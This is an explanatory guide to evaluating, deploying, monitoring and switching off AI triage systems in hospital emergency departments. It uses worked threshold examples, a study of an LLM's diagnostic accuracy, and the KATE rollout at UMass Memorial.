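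A good ranking does not guarantee good results at a particular threshold. Suppose two critically ill patients score 0.40 and 0.16, and three other patients score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The critically ill patient has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. At a threshold of 0.15, the system catches both critically ill patients and raises one false alert. At a second hospital, similar patients get exactly half those scores, perhaps because nurses there record fewer medical problems. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.83, but at the same threshold the system catches only one of the two critically ill patients.

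Ashour likewise concludes that the AUC does not establish that these systems are better than conventional triage at the thresholds hospitals would use. Results from the four studies differed far more than chance would explain. The AUC in a comparable new setting could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922, and that range is itself uncertain because it comes from only four studies. The review also projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. These figures depend on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, so a hospital should not treat them as observed results.

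### From a threshold to a daily workload

A hypothetical emergency department has 60,000 visits a year, and 2% of its patients, or 1,200, are critically ill. A system with a sensitivity of 85% catches 1,020 of them and misses 180. If its specificity is 90%, it also raises false alerts for 5,880 of the other 58,800 patients, so about 15% of its alerts are correct.

The table shows what happens if the hospital moves the threshold. The first and last rows are based on the assumption that the scores of critically ill and other patients follow two bell curves of equal width.

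| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alerts a year | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 75% | 95% | 900 | 300 | 2,940 | 8 |
| Middle | 85% | 90% | 1,020 | 180 | 5,880 | 16 |
| Lower | 93% | 80% | 1,116 | 84 | 11,760 | 32 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the lower one catches 96 more critically ill patients and adds 5,880 false alerts, about 61 for each extra patient caught. If every alert puts someone at level 2, urgent patients compete with 32 wrongly flagged people a day. With the higher threshold, the harm falls instead on the 300 critically ill patients the system misses. The hospital should choose the threshold itself, because the vendor does not know how many beds and nurses the hospital has.

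Even the middle row is optimistic, because it requires an AUC of about 0.95 on the same assumption. A model with the pooled AUC of 0.874 would raise about 16,000 false alerts a year if it were set to reach a sensitivity of 85%. If its specificity were kept at 90%, it would catch only about 63% of the critically ill patients. Nurses using the ESI alone would miss about 216 of the 1,200, based on the pooled sensitivity of 82% that Wandl and colleagues found. A hospital could therefore buy a system with a respectable AUC that misses more critically ill patients than its nurses do.

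### Diagnosing from records is a different task

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked it for up to five possible diagnoses for each. Using the information available at triage, the model listed the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 67.1% of patients. Two physicians given the same information did so for 55.3% and 50.0%. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the model.

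This is good evidence that an LLM can suggest diagnoses from real, untidy records, but the test differed from live triage in several ways. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, reports that the researchers sampled only patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. The study therefore cannot show how often the model would over-triage patients who went home. The triage information included the nurse's note and assigned urgency level, so the model already had the result of the task that a triage system is meant to support. The two physicians were internists, not emergency physicians or triage nurses.

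A diagnosis also does not determine how long a patient can wait. A model may correctly identify a kidney stone without establishing whether the man's pain is severe enough for level 2. A nurse can rightly put a grey, sweating woman at level 2 before anyone has a diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency test a proof of concept and note that decisions in the department often concern triage and immediate treatment more than diagnosis. A separate experiment with teaching cases is closer to what triage requires. In it, an earlier version of the model did not list significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than physicians did.

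The model failed to list the right diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients. Wei Xing, a researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the paper does not analyse whether such errors are more common among older patients or people who do not speak English. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, told Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the result does not mean deploying the model will make a difference to patients.

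### Past data and silent mode

A hospital's own past visits are more relevant test data than any published sample, but they can make a system look more accurate than it is, because staff add to a record throughout a visit. For example, a blood pressure measured an hour after triage would not be available when the system assesses a new patient. Testers should use only values that staff had entered before the nurse chose a triage level.

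Silent mode tests the system on live data, including incomplete records. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on past data to 0.50 on live patients, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Clinicians never saw the faulty predictions, so the failure did not affect anyone's treatment.

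The number of critically ill patients determines how long silent mode has to last. Measuring a sensitivity of 85% to within five percentage points either way takes about 196 critically ill patients. The invented department, which sees 100 a month, would need two months. For a group that makes up a tenth of those patients, the same precision would take about 20 months. For small groups, the hospital will have to accept a rougher estimate or pool its data with other hospitals that use the same version. It will also have to keep checking after the launch.

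Other specialties use this stage for more than measuring accuracy. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires checks for bias across patient groups, and stress tests with difficult inputs, before a system moves on. In triage, difficult inputs could include swapped heart and respiratory rates or a child registered as an adult. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS system for which results from the silent stage informed the settings and the safety case that English hospitals must write. A hospital that uses silent results to adjust its threshold should choose the threshold on the first month's patients and test it on the second month's.

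The hospital also has to decide what happens if someone checking the silent output notices that a waiting patient is in danger. That person should tell the nurse at once and mark the case as no longer silent.

Silent mode cannot show whether nurses will follow wrong advice, because it gives them no advice. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a step towards a prospective test of whether patients do better.

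### Limited use and a fair comparison

During limited use, reviewers should look at every downgrade and a random sample of accepted recommendations within a day, while the hospital can still call a patient back. They also need something to compare the results with, and the quality of that comparison depends on how the hospital schedules the rollout.

A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest way to evaluate a system, but it has the same weakness as the TriageGO study. Suppose Department A starts using a system in April, and its median stay falls from 310 to 290 minutes. Over the same months, the median stay in Department B, which has not started using it, falls from 305 to 293 minutes. About 12 of Department A's 20 minutes probably have nothing to do with the system, leaving about 8 that may be due to it.

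In a stepped introduction, all departments get the system, but on different dates, and those still waiting show what would have happened without it. The hospital group should draw the order by lot, because otherwise the most enthusiastic department, or the one in the most trouble, will probably go first. Even then, with only three or four departments, a closed ward in one can distort the result.

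Randomising patients or shifts can give stronger evidence, even in a single department. However, nurses learn from the recommendations and apply what they have learned when none are shown, so the system's effect looks smaller than it is. For a group with several departments, introducing the system in stages, with the departments in random order, is usually the best compromise, since the group has to schedule the launches anyway.

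### KATE at UMass Memorial

UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, began a pilot of the commercial triage system KATE in two emergency departments in February 2023. In April 2025, it announced that it was extending KATE to five more. The software reads the patient's record while the nurse works, but the nurse chooses an ESI level first and sees an alert only if KATE's level differs, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*. Alerts can also expose typing errors, such as a respiratory rate of 18 entered as the heart rate.

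Nurses feared that managers would use the tool to punish mistakes. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that managers assured the nurses' union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding it.

The share of correct ESI levels is the only result with published figures. Worcester Business Journal reports a rise from 55% to 65%, and Ken Shanahan, the medical center's senior director of emergency medicine, told TechTarget that the share had reached "65%, 70%". The hospital had also updated its ESI and was running other improvement projects, so KATE may account for only part of the rise. Neither article gives the standard used to judge which levels were correct. If the hospital had counted KATE's own level as correct, this share would have risen whenever a nurse accepted an alert, even a wrong one.

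The hospital or the vendor reported the other benefits. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* reports that fewer patients left without being seen and that staff filed fewer triage incident reports than a year earlier, but gives no numbers. It also says an internal review found that KATE could have flagged sepsis patients an hour earlier. This does not show that anyone received antibiotics sooner. The hospital's press release credits KATE with reducing alert fatigue but also gives no figures.

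Shanahan tells two stories about KATE. On its first day, KATE caught a mistake like one the hospital had recently investigated. Within weeks, a nurse disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. Both stories suggest that an alert can be useful, but people rarely tell stories about alerts that nurses were right to ignore. Independent evidence is scarce in the earlier research too. Six of the 12 researchers who wrote KATE's development study, *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020), worked for Mednition, the company that makes KATE.

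### What to monitor and how often

Hospitals have little research to guide them once a system is live. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies and reports on clinical AI after its development, and most of the evidence from live use came from radiology. They conclude that monitoring is easier to act on when it is linked to a corrective step, so each measure below needs a named person to respond to it. Their intervals and limits are suggestions.

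| Measure | How often | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-rule violations | Every case, immediately | A single violation |
| Missing or impossible inputs | Daily | A rate twice that in silent mode |
| Software version and failed recommendations | Daily | Any unannounced change |
| Patients' ages and complaints, and the share above the threshold | Weekly | A value outside the range seen in silent mode |
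| Overrides by direction, reason and department | Monthly | More downgrades, or a sudden fall in all overrides |
| Under-triage among all critically ill patients | Monthly | Sensitivity below the floor |
| Under-triage by age, sex, ethnic group and language | Quarterly | A gap wider than the hospital's limit |

Subgroup results need to be assessed over a longer period because the numbers are small. Suppose the system normally misses 15% of critically ill patients, and one language group has ten such patients a month. Even if nothing has changed, the system will miss three or more of them in about 18% of months. Over three months, it would miss nine or more of 30 only about 3% of the time, so a result that bad should be investigated. Reviewers should still read each missed patient's record without waiting for the quarterly figure.

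A fall in overrides can be as worrying as a rise. It may mean that the system has improved, or that nurses have stopped checking it. The monthly sample of accepted recommendations helps to distinguish the two.

Drift, a change over time that alters a system's performance, can begin with the data. In the invented department, 11.5% of patients score above the middle threshold. If that share reaches 15% in a week with about 1,150 visits, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The cause could be an influenza outbreak, a new thermometer that reads too high or a renamed field in the record system, and each requires a different response.

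The inputs can also stay the same while the outcomes they predict change. If the hospital opens a ward for patients who need more care than usual but not intensive care, fewer patients with the same vital signs will go to intensive care, so the model's risk estimates will be too high. The hospital can detect this kind of drift only by comparing predictions with outcomes.

### How the system contaminates its own data

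A live triage system affects the records the hospital later uses to evaluate and retrain it. Suppose 100 patients have a type of chest pain that belongs at level 2, and the system wrongly recommends level 3 for all of them. Without the system, nurses put 70 at level 2 and 30 at level 3. Once they see the recommendation, they put only 40 at level 2 and 60 at level 3. The system's agreement with the nurses doubles from 30% to 60%, although triage has become worse. A new version trained on these later levels would learn the mistake more strongly, because twice as many of them are wrong.

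Using outcomes as the reference standard creates the opposite problem. The system in the middle row of the threshold table flags 1,020 of the 1,200 patients who would become critically ill under ordinary care. If earlier treatment keeps 200 of the flagged patients out of intensive care, the records will contain only 1,000 critically ill patients, 820 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity falls from 85% to 82%, and the 200 patients the system helped count as false alerts. A model retrained on these records would learn to rate similar patients as low risk, even though these 200 avoided intensive care only because staff treated them early.

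Triage levels that nurses recorded before the launch can also skew a new version of the system. Shanahan told Worcester Business Journal that some UMass nurses used to give sicker patients a less urgent level so that a clinician in the rapid-treatment area would see them sooner.

The hospital can limit the recommendations' influence on the data it uses to monitor the system in several ways. It can record the nurse's own triage level before the recommendation appears, although her judgement will still change as she learns from the system. It can keep the data from silent mode as a permanent test set, and ask experts who have not seen the recommendation to judge a sample of new cases. It can also withhold the recommendation for a small random share of patients, while keeping the fixed safety rules on for everyone. This gives the cleanest comparison, but it needs ethical approval and becomes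 harder to justify as evidence of a benefit grows.

### Testing and approving updates

An update may be a new model, threshold, prompt, guideline or input field, and any of these can change which patients wait.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has provided an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent adult visits but not extending the system to children. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk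 systems that continue to learn after sale.

An authorised plan does not show that the new version works at a particular hospital. The buyer should ask to see the plan, require advance notice of each update in the contract, and run its own tests:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and list every patient whose triage level changes.
2. Repeat the consistency, matched-pair and safety-rule tests.
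3. Run the new version silently beside the old one.
4. Introduce it in one department, tell the nurses what has changed, and keep the old version ready.

The old and new versions of a model may both catch 170 of 200 critically ill patients, even though the new one misses 12 whom the old one caught and catches 12 whom the old one missed. Clinicians can use the list of patients whose results changed to check whether the 12 new misses have something in common, such as age or a missing measurement. Even a change of threshold requires most of these tests, because it changes which patients are on the borderline.

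### Switching off and returning to ordinary triage

Some faults should stop the system immediately, including breaking a binding safety rule, attaching a recommendation to the wrong patient, running an untested version and failing to write the log. Falling accuracy is harder to judge, so it helps to set one limit for a review and another for switching the system off. For example, if the sensitivity floor is 80% and a hospital sees 100 critically ill patients in a month, a review could follow if the system catches only 79 of them. If it catches about 72 or fewer, the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the floor, and the hospital should switch it off.

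The nurse in charge needs the authority and the means to switch the system off at any hour without calling the vendor. Restarting it should be a separate decision, made by someone responsible for clinical safety after the hospital has found the cause of the problem and repeated the relevant tests.

Switching the system off does not correct the triage levels that patients already have. The invented department receives about seven patients an hour, so a fault that goes unnoticed for six hours affects about 41 people. Staff should be able to list them from the audit trail within minutes. Nurses then reassess those still waiting, starting with anyone for whom the system recommended a less urgent level than the nurse first chose. A clinician reviews the records of those who have gone home.

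When the system is down, new arrivals go through ordinary ESI triage, with paper forms if the record system is also down. Nurses who have relied on recommendations for a year may be slower without them, so the department may need a second triage nurse for the first few hours. Regular practice shifts without the system also let the hospital collect triage levels that nurses chose without seeing a recommendation.
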